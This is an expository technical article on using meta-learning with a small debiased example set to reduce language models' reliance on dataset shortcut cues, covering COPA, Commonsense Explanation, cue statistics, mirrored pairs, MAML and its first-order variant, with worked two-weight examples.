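# Meta-learning from a small debiased set to reduce a language model's reliance on dataset shortcuts

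## Shortcuts, hard instances and debiased examples

A language model can score well on a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. If a dataset's writers tended to put the word "not" in the correct answers, a model trained on that dataset can learn to look for "not" and ignore the question. A *cue* is a feature like this one that predicts the label (the correct answer) in one dataset but is not part of the task. A model takes a *shortcut* when it relies on a cue instead of the reasoning the task's designers wanted to test. The shortcut goes unnoticed as long as the same people wrote the training and test questions. The model tends to fail on questions where the cue is absent or points to the wrong answer.

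One remedy keeps the flawed training data and adds a small *debiased set* of examples in which the known cues do not predict the label. The model trains on the ordinary data, and its errors on the debiased set are then used to correct what it learned. The central study of this method, *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2021), tested it with 100 debiased examples on COPA, a commonsense reasoning benchmark.

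Some vocabulary first. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which Google and Facebook released in 2018 and 2019, begin by learning from large amounts of general text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller dataset for a single task. The *loss* is a number that measures how far the model's answers on some examples lie from the correct ones. Its *gradient* gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, would raise the loss fastest. A *gradient step* moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

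$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the step size. Fine-tuning repeats this step many times on small batches of *training data*. Researchers hold back some labelled examples as *validation data*, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop, and keep a separate test set for the final score.

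A validation set split at random from the training data contains the same shortcut cues, so a model that relies on them still scores well. In the form of *meta-learning* relevant here, the model takes a few trial training steps on ordinary data (the inner loop), is tested on other examples, and has its parameters updated to reduce the error on that test (the outer loop). If the other examples are free of the cue, a model that has just learned the cue does badly on them, and the update reduces its reliance on the cue.

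### The two datasets

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, has 1,000 questions about everyday cause and effect. Each gives a premise and two choices, and the task is to pick the more plausible cause or result. For example, given the premise "The man lost his balance on the ladder," a reader chooses whether the result was "He fell off the ladder" or "He climbed up the ladder." Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, report that two people answering the questions agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.965, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). COPA's developers replaced the 26 questions on which the two disagreed. They randomised the order of the choices, so that guessing earns 50%, and divided the questions at random into a development set and a test set of 500 each.

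COPA came without training data, and its organisers expected competitors to bring knowledge from elsewhere. Researchers who fine-tune models on COPA train on its 500 development questions. In a set that small, even accidental imbalances of wording can be large enough for a model to learn.

In Commonsense Explanation, the model receives a statement that makes no sense and has to pick the reason why from three choices. For the statement "He drinks apple", the choices are "Apple juice are very tasty and milk too", "Apple can not be drunk" and "Apple cannot eat a human" (the rough English is in the original). The second is correct, and it is also the only one that contains "not" as a separate word.

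Wang, Liang and colleagues (2019) introduced the dataset with 2,021 questions in *Does It Make Sense?* and tried to keep shortcuts out of it. They knew that models had done well on an earlier story-completion test by reading only the candidate endings. So they asked their writers for wrong reasons that were true in themselves and reused the main words of the false statement, and for a right reason that was neither too long nor too short.

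These precautions did not deal with negation. The group expanded the dataset for a shared task, with 10,000 training questions. In *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) found that negative words such as "not", "no" and "cannot" were about three times as common in correct reasons as in wrong ones. In the development and test questions, which they had checked more strictly, these words were about 40% more common in correct reasons. This happens because the natural way to explain why a statement is absurd is to point out what cannot be the case.

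### Measuring a cue

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) introduced the standard way to measure how much a single token (a word or a piece of one) reveals. The dataset it studied asks a model to pick the unstated assumption that makes an argument work. BERT reached 77% in its best run, three points below untrained people. It reached 71% when it saw only the two candidate assumptions, without the argument.

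Take a dataset of $n$ questions, each with two choices numbered 1 and 2. Write $T_1^{(i)}$ and $T_2^{(i)}$ for the sets of tokens in the two choices of question $i$, and $y_i$ for the number of the correct choice. A token $k$ can only help to tell the choices apart if exactly one of them contains it. Call the set of questions where this is so $A_k$. The *applicability* of the token is the size of that set:

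$$\alpha_k = |A_k|$$

(This $\alpha_k$ has nothing to do with the step size above.) The *productivity* is the share of those questions in which the choice containing the token is correct:

$$\pi_k = \frac{\left|\{\, i \in A_k : k \in T_{y_i}^{(i)} \,\}\right|}{|A_k|}$$

The *coverage* is the share of all questions to which the token applies, $\xi_k = \alpha_k / n$. With $m$ choices per question, a token whose productivity exceeds $1/m$ helps a model.

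Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, applied these measures to COPA's 500 training questions. The token with the highest coverage is "a", which separates the two choices in 106 questions (21.2%). The choice with "a" is correct in 61 of those 106, a productivity of 57.5%. "The" has a productivity of only 38.8% over 85 questions, so a model does better by picking the choice without it.

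A model that picked the choice with "a" when only one choice contained it, and guessed otherwise, would get 61 questions right plus half of the remaining 394, for a total of 258 out of 500, or 51.6%. By the same calculation, none of the five tokens with the widest coverage gives more than 52%. The count of 61 out of 106 is also only about one and a half standard deviations above the 53 expected by chance, so the pattern for "a" could be an accident of a small sample. Single-token cues alone would hardly be a problem for COPA.

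In Commonsense Explanation, by contrast, Kavumba and colleagues found that "not" has a productivity of 72% and a coverage of 47% in the training data. They reused the formula for two choices, and its natural reading for three is that the token appears in one reason and in neither of the others. On that reading, "not" appears in only one reason in 47 of every 100 questions, and that reason is correct in about 34 of them. Guessing on the other 53 adds nearly 18 correct answers, so a model using only this word would score about 51%, against 33.3% by chance. In the development data, where "not" has a productivity of 59% and a coverage of 40%, the same rule gives about 44%. The second token on their list, "to", has a productivity of 35% in training and 33% in development, which is close to chance for three choices.

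### Answer-only tests and the easy/hard split

Counting tokens one at a time misses cues that predict the answer only in combination. A more general check is to train an *answer-only model*, which sees the choices without the question. This model should score at chance if the choices carry no information about which one is correct.

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the answer choices from COPA and got a mean accuracy of 59.6% over three runs, with a spread of 2.3 points, where chance is 50%. No single token can explain accuracy this high, and the test questions were new to the model, so at least some of the patterns it learned hold beyond the training sample. The shortcuts are much stronger in Commonsense Explanation, where Kavumba and colleagues report choices-only accuracies of 82.1% for the smaller version of RoBERTa and 85.4% for the larger, against 33.3% by chance.

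Both groups then used the answer-only model to sort the test questions. An *easy instance* is a question that the model answered correctly in all three runs, and every other question is a *hard instance*. COPA's 500 test questions divide into 190 easy and 310 hard. Commonsense Explanation has 1,572 easy and 449 hard, a total of 2,021, which is the size of the original 2019 release. The split tests whether a model given the whole question still does better where the cues help. BERT fine-tuned on COPA did, scoring 83.9% on the easy questions and 71.9% on the hard ones.

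The names "easy" and "hard" are stronger than the procedure justifies, since "hard" means only that one fairly weak model failed at least once in three attempts. On COPA, the answer-only model gets about 298 of the 500 questions right in an average run. These include all 190 easy questions, which leaves about 108 correct among the 310 hard ones, or 35%. The sorting itself explains part of the shortfall, because a model that guessed at random would get only about 43% right on the questions it failed at least once. The rest suggests that many hard questions do contain cues, and that these cues point to the wrong choice. A model that merely stopped using cues would do better on the hard questions and worse on the easy ones without reasoning any better.

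The "easy" label is also imprecise. Three runs of random guessing would all be right on about 62 of COPA's 500 questions, so some of the 190 easy questions may have been labeled easy by chance. Some may also be easier for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. A 2017 system that used word associations from a large body of text scored 75.3% on the easy questions and 69.0% on the hard ones, even though it never trained on COPA and so could not have learned its token imbalances. Two older systems of the same type showed gaps of less than five points, so the difference in difficulty is probably modest. Still, a gap of a few points between the two subsets is weak evidence of a shortcut.

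Questions that are hard for one model can still contain cues that a stronger model can use. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-choice questions from the examination for Ukrainian judges and showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, only the answer choices, eight times per question in shuffled order. He discarded every question that Haiku got right five times or more. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance, but GPT-5.6, a stronger model from OpenAI, answered 51.5% correctly, also from the choices alone. Most of the other models he tried found almost no usable cues once he had corrected for their preference for particular answer positions, so this kind of filter does work against models of similar strength, but it gives no assurance about stronger ones.

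A model can also answer correctly without seeing the question by using the knowledge the test is meant to measure. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the answer choices and read the written reasoning of three of them. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as picking the "messiest" number, but often the model inferred the missing question and answered it. On a set of school science questions, the inferred question matched the real one in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it answered incorrectly. Such inference is a less likely explanation for a 2019 model that has learned to look for "not", but because it is possible, an answer-only score gives only an upper limit on the damage from shortcuts.

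### Mirrored pairs

A cue is useless if it is right exactly as often as it is wrong. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues wrote new COPA questions by hand to create this balance. One original question asks why a stain came out of a shirt. The choices are "I bleached the shirt", which is correct, and "I patched the shirt". The new question keeps both choices but changes the premise to "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", which makes "I patched the shirt" correct. The two questions form a *mirrored pair*.

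In the original training set, "a" applies to 106 questions and is right in 61. Each of the 106 gains a twin with the same choices and the opposite answer, so "a" now applies to 212 questions and is right in 61 + 45 = 106 of them, a productivity of 50%. The same is true of every other token, and of anything else a model could learn from the choices alone, such as their length or how plausible they sound out of context. A model that ignores the premise has to give the same answer to both questions of a pair, so it gets exactly one right.

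Five fluent English speakers with a background in language processing wrote 500 new premises, one for each training question. Their instructions were to reuse as many words of the old premise as possible, match its length and style, keep the overlap between premise and choices small, and avoid any direct association between the premise and the correct choice. The resulting dataset, Balanced COPA, has 1,000 training questions and the original 500 test questions. The 2021 study took its 100 debiased examples for COPA from Balanced COPA.

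To check quality, the group had three crowdworkers answer each of 100 original and 100 balanced questions. By majority vote, the workers got all of the original questions and 97% of the balanced ones right. They agreed noticeably less on the balanced questions (Fleiss' kappa of 0.798, against 0.973 on the originals). Some of the new questions require closer reading. In one original question, the premise is "I received a package in the mail", the correct answer is "The package triggered my curiosity", and the wrong answer is a trip to the post office. The mirrored premise, "I received someone's package in the mail", makes the post office correct, but a reader who skims past "someone's" will miss the change.

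Mirroring does not remove cues that link the premise to a choice. A program that used only word co-occurrence could solve both shirt questions, because "stain" tends to occur with "bleach" and "hole" with "patch". This is a concern for COPA. Gordon and colleagues list five systems built mainly on word co-occurrence that scored between 58.8% and 65.4% on the test questions, about as far above chance as the answer-only model or further. It is debatable whether such associations are cues or a crude form of the knowledge that COPA is supposed to test.

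Niven and Kao found the same limit. They mirrored their own dataset by negating claims, and BERT's best score on the mirrored test fell to 53%. When they also trained the model on mirrored data, its accuracy rose above chance again because it had learned regularities in the combination of claim and assumption.

The new premises could also be recognizable by their wording. Several of them describe something that did "not" happen "anymore", as with the shirt. A model able to tell new premises from old ones could keep using "a" as before on the old ones and reverse the rule on the new ones. Whether any model does this is unknown, but the possibility is a reason to read "debiased" as a claim only about the cues that someone has looked for.

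### Shortcuts in current models

The results on COPA and Commonsense Explanation come from models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but benchmarks still contain cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can exploit the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, using features such as negation, hedging and length. This does not establish whether language models use those features.

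Language models do follow cues in some settings. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and added a sentence with the user's opinion. They measured the chance that a model rates a correct solution above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Without any fine-tuning, the models averaged 0.113 when the opinions were usually wrong, because they were following the opinion. With the sentence removed, they reached 0.619. These models have between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, so the figures are only weak evidence about the strongest systems.

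The closest evidence for frontier models concerns how they reach their answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct on hard science problems, depending on the model, came from guessing, numerical search or other routes that bypass the required derivation. This failing is broader than reliance on a cue in the wording, but neither shows up in the score.

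In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) give the most direct test of cues in the sense used here. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, has well-known cues in the second sentence, such as negation. They gave eight language models 368 new items that no model could have seen, some in the style of MNLI and some written to avoid its best-known cues. With all the nouns deleted, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the cue-free items. With the function words deleted instead, including "not", all seven models tested this way kept a larger share on the cue-free items. So the models do use the cues, at least when there is little else to go on.

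The models can also answer correctly without the cues. All eight scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items, only slightly below their scores on the items with cues. The items were fairly easy, most had a single human annotator, and "cue-free" again means free only of the cues the authors knew to rule out.

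## How the meta-learning procedure works

The 2021 algorithm adapts model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) originally developed MAML, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, to train models that could learn a new task from very few examples, such as telling five kinds of object apart after seeing one picture of each. Kavumba and colleagues chose it because it is "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with any model trained by gradient steps.

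### Model-agnostic meta-learning

MAML trains on many related tasks and looks for starting parameters from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn any one of them. It needs two batches of examples from each task $i$: a batch $A_i$ to learn from and a batch $B_i$ to test on. Write $L(\theta; D)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the data $D$. The inner loop starts from $\theta$ and takes a gradient step on the first batch:

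$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta; A_i)$$

The outer loop measures how well the adapted parameters $\theta_i'$ do on the second batch, and moves the starting point so that this loss falls:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L(\theta_i'; B_i)$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size of the outer loop. The subscript in $\nabla_\theta$ means that the gradient is taken with respect to the starting parameters, even though the loss is computed with the adapted ones. The gradient therefore measures how the loss after inner training would change if that training had started from slightly different parameters. MAML then discards the adapted parameters and begins the next round from the new $\theta$.

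Finn and colleagues illustrate the method with sine waves. Each task is to reproduce a wave with its own height and horizontal shift from a few points on it. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) explains why ordinary training on all the waves together fails in a version of this problem. Because the shifts are random, the waves average out to zero, so the best single prediction is a flat line, which is not useful. The starting point found by MAML also predicts roughly a flat line, but after some gradient steps on ten points from a wave, the model closely follows that wave. A starting point can therefore be excellent for MAML even if it is useless as a finished model, because MAML optimizes how well the model performs after further training.

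### The first-order version

The outer gradient is expensive. For a single inner step, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta'; B) = (I - \alpha H)\, \nabla L(\theta'; B)$$

The term $\nabla L(\theta'; B)$ on the right is the ordinary gradient on the test batch, computed at the adapted parameters. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss $L(\theta; A)$, a matrix of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each component of the gradient changes with each parameter. The term $\alpha H$ appears because the inner step depends on the starting point.

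With $k$ inner steps there are $k$ such factors, each computed at the parameters from a different step, so a program must store all the steps. The larger RoBERTa model has 355 million parameters, and its Hessian would have that many rows and columns. Programs avoid forming the full matrix by computing its product with a vector directly, but this takes an additional backward pass through the network.

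The *first-order update* leaves out $\alpha H$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla L(\theta'; B)$$

First-order MAML treats the inner steps as a fixed shift that is the same from any starting point. Nichol and colleagues note that it is very simple to program. The program samples a task, runs the inner steps, computes an ordinary gradient at the parameters they reach, and passes that gradient to the outer optimizer as if it had been computed at the starting point.

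Finn and colleagues found that the first-order approximation had almost no effect on accuracy. They compared it with the *full update*, which keeps the Hessian term, on MiniImagenet, a benchmark for classifying images from a few examples, with five classes to choose from. Given one example per class, the first-order version reached 48.07% and the full update reached 48.70%, a difference well inside the margin of error. With five examples per class, the scores were 63.15% and 63.11%. Dropping the extra pass made the network computation about 33% faster. They suggest as a partial explanation that networks of the kind they used are almost linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives close to zero. The result is encouraging for a language model, but it may not hold there because the networks tested were small image networks with four convolutional layers.

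*Making Scalable Meta Learning Practical*, a later paper by Choe, Mehta and colleagues on larger models, makes the same kind of saving by replacing a matrix of derivatives from the inner problem with the identity matrix.

### Stochastic-Update Meta-Learning

Kavumba and colleagues call their algorithm Stochastic-Update Meta-Learning. It takes two datasets, the ordinary training data and the debiased set, and two step sizes, $\alpha$ for the inner loop and $\beta$ for the outer loop. In the notation used above, it runs as follows:

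1. Set $\theta$ to the parameters of the pretrained language model.
2. Draw a random batch $D_j$ from the debiased set and put it aside.
3. Starting from $\theta_0 = \theta$, take $k$ trial steps. For each step $i$ from 1 to $k$, draw a new random batch $B_i$ of ordinary training data and compute $\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_{i-1}; B_i)$.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on $D_j$ at the end point $\theta_k$, and apply it to the starting parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla L(\theta_k; D_j)$.
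5. Go back to step 2 until training ends.

The debiased batch plays no part in the trial steps, so it makes no difference that the algorithm draws it before them.

Kavumba and colleagues illustrate the idea with two COPA questions that share the choices "She was in a good mood" and "She was nervous". In the ordinary training question, a woman hummed, and the correct explanation is her good mood. That choice also contains the word "a", and after some trial steps on questions like this, the model has begun to favor choices with "a". In the debiased question, the woman trembled, so "She was nervous" is correct and a model that follows the cue gets it wrong. The resulting gradient counters the preference for "a", and the outer loop applies it to the parameters the model had before the trial steps.

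MAML draws the learning and testing batches from the same task, so the outer loss measures how well a few examples prepare the model for others of the same kind. Here the batches deliberately differ. The cue predicts the label only in the ordinary batch, so the procedure trains the model to reduce its reliance on shortcuts rather than to learn new tasks quickly.

The algorithm also departs from standard MAML in three ways to reduce computation and memory use. Kavumba and colleagues argue that applying MAML directly would be very slow because every inner step would use the whole training set. They use small random batches instead, and compare this to treating each batch as a separate task. For the same reason, they compute the outer loss on a random batch from the debiased set rather than on all of it. This saves little computation for COPA, whose debiased set has only 100 examples, and somewhat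 more for Commonsense Explanation, whose set has 576. Finally, they use the first-order version of MAML because the full update would require storing the computation of all the inner steps, which they considered impractical for large language models on the hardware of the time.

Memory was tight because the study ran on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes. At the usual 32 bits per number, 355 million parameters take up about 1.4 gigabytes. The first-order version stores five sets of numbers that size: the lasting parameters, a trial copy, a gradient, and two running averages kept by Adam, the optimizer used in the outer loop. Together these take up about 7 gigabytes, leaving about 9 for the intermediate results of a single pass through the network. The full update would have had to fit the intermediate results of $k$ passes into that space.

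Treating batches as tasks uses the word "task" quite loosely. COPA's training batches are all random samples of the same dataset, so they differ only by chance, whereas the sine waves differ in what the model has to learn. Murty, Hashimoto and Manning argue in *DReCa* that meta-learning had not yet succeeded in language research because there was no well-defined supply of tasks, so researchers treated whole datasets as tasks. With only a handful of datasets for any problem, the models tended to overfit. Kavumba and colleagues avoid this shortage because they do not need the model to adapt to anything new. They use one task throughout, and "meta-learning" refers mainly to the two nested loops.

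### The role of the ordinary training data

In the printed algorithm, the trial steps never change the lasting parameters. Only step 4 updates them, using a gradient computed entirely from debiased examples. (Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, also changes them, but does not depend on the data.) The ordinary training questions, which are far more numerous, affect the outcome only by determining $\theta_k$, the point at which the algorithm computes that gradient.

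This is easy to miss, because it is natural to picture the method as ordinary fine-tuning with a correction added. An algorithm that fits that picture better is Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced alongside their analysis of first-order MAML. Reptile also takes $k$ trial steps, but then moves the lasting parameters part of the way towards the place where the trial ended:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\theta_k - \theta)$$

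The value of $\epsilon$ sets how far the parameters move toward their values after the trial. The parameters therefore keep some of what the model learned in the trial, whereas in Stochastic-Update Meta-Learning they keep none of it. Under the full update, the ordinary data would also have an influence through the factors $(I - \alpha H)$, which come from the ordinary loss and can change the direction of the debiased gradient or shrink it. Even then, no gradient step on ordinary data would be kept after the round ends.

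The size of the trial steps determines how much the ordinary data matter. If the steps are very small, $\theta_k$ is almost the same as $\theta$, and the procedure is almost the same as training on the debiased set alone. A model trained only on the debiased examples is therefore the obvious comparison, but Kavumba and colleagues did not report one.

### An example with two weights

The difference between these updates is easiest to see in a model small enough to calculate by hand. Let the model have two weights, $a$ and $b$, and predict $a x_1 + b x_2$. The input $x_1$ is the real feature and $x_2$ is the cue. The label $y$ is either 1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error:

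$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a x_1 + b x_2 - y)^2$$

The ordinary training example has the input $(1, 1)$ and the label 1. The debiased pair has the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, both with the label 1. Each example also has a copy with every sign flipped, such as $(-1, -1)$ with the label −1, so that both labels occur. A flipped copy has the same gradient as its original, so the calculation can omit the copies. In the ordinary data the cue always equals the label, so it is indistinguishable from the real feature. In the debiased pair the cue equals the label in only one of the two examples.

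The gradient of the loss with respect to $(a, b)$ is the error times the input. For the ordinary example, this is

$$g_{\text{ord}} = (a + b - 1)\,(1, 1)$$

For the debiased pair, it is the average of $(a + b - 1)(1, 1)$ and $(a - b - 1)(1, -1)$, which simplifies to

$$g_{\text{deb}} = (a - 1,\; b)$$

All the calculations start from the weights $(0, 0)$ and use 0.1 for both step sizes.

**First-order update.** At $(0, 0)$, the ordinary gradient is $(-1, -1)$. One trial step leads to

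$$(0, 0) - 0.1 \times (-1, -1) = (0.1, 0.1)$$

The trial has raised the weight on the cue as much as the weight on the real feature. At this point the debiased gradient is $(0.1 - 1,\; 0.1) = (-0.9, 0.1)$. Applied to the starting weights, it gives

$$(0, 0) - 0.1 \times (-0.9, 0.1) = (0.09, -0.01)$$

**Full update.** The Hessian of the ordinary loss has a 1 in all four places, so $I - 0.1H$ has 0.9 on the diagonal and −0.1 off it. Multiplying the debiased gradient by this matrix gives

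$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.9 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.82 \\ 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new weights are $(0, 0) - 0.1 \times (-0.82, 0.18) = (0.082, -0.018)$.

**Debiased data alone.** With no trial step, the debiased gradient at $(0, 0)$ is $(-1, 0)$, and the new weights are $(0.1, 0)$.

**Equal mix.** Averaging the ordinary gradient $(-1, -1)$ and the debiased gradient $(-1, 0)$ gives $(-1, -0.5)$, and the new weights are $(0.1, 0.05)$.

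The table also includes a step on ordinary data alone. The last two columns show the model's predictions for two inputs, one where the cue agrees with the label and one where it contradicts it. The correct prediction is 1 for both.

| Update | New weights $(a, b)$ | Prediction for $(1, 1)$ | Prediction for $(1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data alone | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Equal mix | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
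| Debiased data alone | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First-order update | (0.09, −0.01) | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Full update | (0.082, −0.018) | 0.064 | 0.1 |

Both meta-learning updates give the cue a negative weight, even though the cue is only useless, not misleading, in the debiased pair. The negative weight offsets in advance the weight that a step on ordinary data will add to the cue. The full update makes the weight more negative because it also accounts for how the trial step depends on the starting weights.

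Where the cue misleads, however, the meta-learning updates do no better than the debiased data alone, and the prediction is 0.1 in all three cases. The prediction for $(1, -1)$ depends only on the difference $a - b$, which the trial step cannot affect because it raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. The trial step only reduces the prediction for $(1, 1)$. The equal mix makes slower progress on $(1, -1)$ because half of its step goes to ordinary data.

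With enough repetitions, every method in the table that uses the debiased pair reaches the weights $(1, 0)$, which predict every example correctly. Training on ordinary data alone leads to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The example therefore illustrates the mechanics but gives no reason to prefer meta-learning to plain training on the debiased pair. The trial steps would add a benefit only if they changed the debiased gradient in a way that separates the real feature from the cue, and whether they do depends on the curvature of the loss.

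### Reported settings

Kavumba and colleagues used plain gradient steps with $\alpha = 0.01$ in the inner loop. This value worked well in the first run, and they kept it for all experiments. They made each inner batch as large as the processor's memory allowed. For the outer loop, they used Adam with $\beta = 0.00001$, a value based on the best step size for ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa. Training lasted at most ten epochs (passes through the data) and stopped early based on the validation loss, measured on a random tenth of the training data.

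The inner step size is a thousand times the outer one, but the two are not directly comparable. A plain gradient step is proportional to the gradient. Adam divides by a running measure of the gradient's recent size, so it typically moves each parameter by about the step size or somewhat less, whether the gradient is large or small. We therefore can't tell from the step sizes alone how far the trial steps moved the parameters. Kavumba and colleagues do not report how much the loss on ordinary data fell between $\theta$ and $\theta_k$, which would be useful to know because a trial in which the model barely learns the cue cannot expose much reliance on it.

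### Gaps in the description

The published algorithm is only nine lines long, and several details that affect the result are missing.

One unclear detail is where the trial steps start, because the algorithm refers to $\theta_0$ without defining it. The explanation above uses the natural reading, that each trial starts from a copy of the current $\theta$. The algorithm's last line supports this reading, because it uses separate symbols for the parameters it updates and those at the end of the trial. But in the accompanying text, the model's parameters "are updated" in the inner loop, and a programmer could easily let the trial steps overwrite $\theta$. The algorithm would then alternate between $k$ ordinary steps on the training data and one on the debiased set. In the two-weight example, one round would give $(0.1, 0.1) - 0.1 \times (-0.9, 0.1) = (0.19, 0.09)$, with a substantial positive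 weight on the cue.

Kavumba and colleagues also do not report the value of $k$. They say only that $k = 1$ would make training unstable, much like a batch size of 1 in ordinary training, and that a large $k$ would make it slow. The warning about $k = 1$ does not hold for MAML in general, since Finn and colleagues used a single inner step when training in their sine-wave experiment.

The choice of $k$ affects what the lasting parameters learn as well as speed. In the two-weight example, ten trial steps bring both weights to about 0.446, which nearly solves the ordinary example. The first-order update from $(0, 0)$ is then about $(0.055, -0.045)$. The prediction for $(1, -1)$ is still 0.1, but the prediction for $(1, 1)$ is only 0.01. After a long trial, the debiased gradient no longer contains what can be learned from the ordinary data within the trial, so the lasting parameters learn very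 little of it.

The number of lasting updates may also depend on $k$. If an epoch is one pass through the 450 ordinary COPA questions used for meta-training, in batches of 32, ten epochs provide about 141 batches. That allows about 141 updates of the lasting parameters with $k = 1$, but only about 28 with $k = 5$. Both the batch size and this meaning of "epoch" are guesses, because the published description gives neither.

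The most important gap in Kavumba and colleagues' description is whether they fine-tuned the model between meta-training and the test. Their background section describes meta-learning as having two phases. In the first, nested loops produce a starting point. In the second, the model is fine-tuned in the ordinary way on a further training set and then evaluated once. They do not mention this second phase when they describe their own experiments, and their appendix lists no settings for it, although it lists settings for the baselines and for both loops of the meta-training. This suggests that they tested $\theta$ directly. However, the outer loop measures the loss only at $\theta_k$, after $k$ steps on ordinary data, and they summarize the goal as a model that can use any training batch to do well on both easy and hard instances. Some fine-tuning before the test would be consistent with that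 goal.

Whether further fine-tuning on ordinary data is harmless depends on how close meta-training came to a complete solution. In the two-weight example, suppose meta-training stops after a single first-order update, at $(0.09, -0.01)$. One more step on ordinary data would move the weights to $(0.182, 0.082)$, and continuing until the ordinary loss reached zero would move them to $(0.55, 0.45)$, with almost as much weight on the cue as on the real feature. If the nested loops had instead reached $(1, 0)$, further ordinary training would change nothing, because the loss would already be zero.

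Kavumba and colleagues also do not say whether the 100 debiased questions they took from Balanced COPA form 50 complete mirrored pairs. The 450 ordinary questions leave out 50 of the original 500 COPA questions, which could be the validation data or the originals of the 50 pairs. If the 100 questions are not complete pairs, the cues may not balance exactly. Even if they are, a random batch will often contain one question from a pair without the other, so the cues cancel only on average over many batches.

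The code would answer most of these questions, but there is no sign that it was released. The paper links to the datasets and to the public library that supplied its RoBERTa models, but not to code for the method. The ACL Anthology entry for Kavumba and colleagues has a PDF and a video but no code. Kavumba's *Publications* page links to datasets for two other papers, including the one that introduced Balanced COPA, but to neither data nor code for this one. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose $k$, the outer batch size and how to treat the model before testing.

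## What the two loops do to the gradients

The inner loop takes a trial step on ordinary examples, and the outer loop then computes its gradient on debiased examples at the resulting parameters. When the trial step is small, a standard approximation splits this gradient into the gradient the debiased examples would give without the step and a correction due to the step.

Let $L_t$ be the loss on a batch of ordinary training data and $L_v$ the loss on a debiased batch. The $v$ stands for "validation" because the debiased batch is used to check the result. At the starting parameters $\theta$, these losses have gradients $g_t$ and $g_v$ and Hessians $H_t$ and $H_v$. A small parameter change $d$ changes the gradient of a loss with Hessian $H$ by about $Hd$.

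### Expanding the update

One trial step moves the parameters by $-\alpha g_t$. The debiased gradient at the new point is therefore about

$$\nabla L_v(\theta - \alpha g_t) \approx g_v - \alpha H_v g_t$$

The approximation leaves out terms in $\alpha^2$ and higher powers. The first-order update follows this gradient. The full update also multiplies it by $I - \alpha H_t$, which gives, to the same accuracy,

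$$(I - \alpha H_t)(g_v - \alpha H_v g_t) \approx g_v - \alpha\,(H_v g_t + H_t g_v)$$

In the two-weight example, this formula gives $(-0.8, 0.2)$, close to the exact $(-0.82, 0.18)$.

The sum in brackets has a simple meaning. The *inner product* $g_v \cdot g_t$ multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds up the results. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. By the product rule,

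$$\nabla (g_v \cdot g_t) = H_v g_t + H_t g_v$$

So the full update is approximately a gradient step on $L_v - \alpha\, g_v \cdot g_t$. It lowers the debiased loss and raises the inner product of the two gradients.

A larger inner product is useful because a gradient step on ordinary data changes the debiased loss by about $-\alpha\, g_v \cdot g_t$. Training on ordinary data therefore improves the model on the debiased examples when the inner product is positive and makes it worse on them when the inner product is negative, as one would expect if learning the cue is the quickest way to fit the ordinary data. *Learning to Generalize* (2017) derives the same inner-product term for a method that trains on some domains (data sources with their own peculiarities) and tests on others. Unlike the full update here, that method also minimizes the loss on the training domains. The inner product is only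 a rough measure of agreement, because it also grows when the gradients get longer without becoming better aligned.

### The term that the first-order update drops

The correction term $H_v g_t$ is the change in the debiased gradient due to the trial step, so including it compensates for how the trial moved the model. The other correction term, $H_t g_v$, describes how the trial step would change if the starting parameters moved along the debiased gradient. The first-order update treats the trial as a fixed shift, so it includes only $H_v g_t$.

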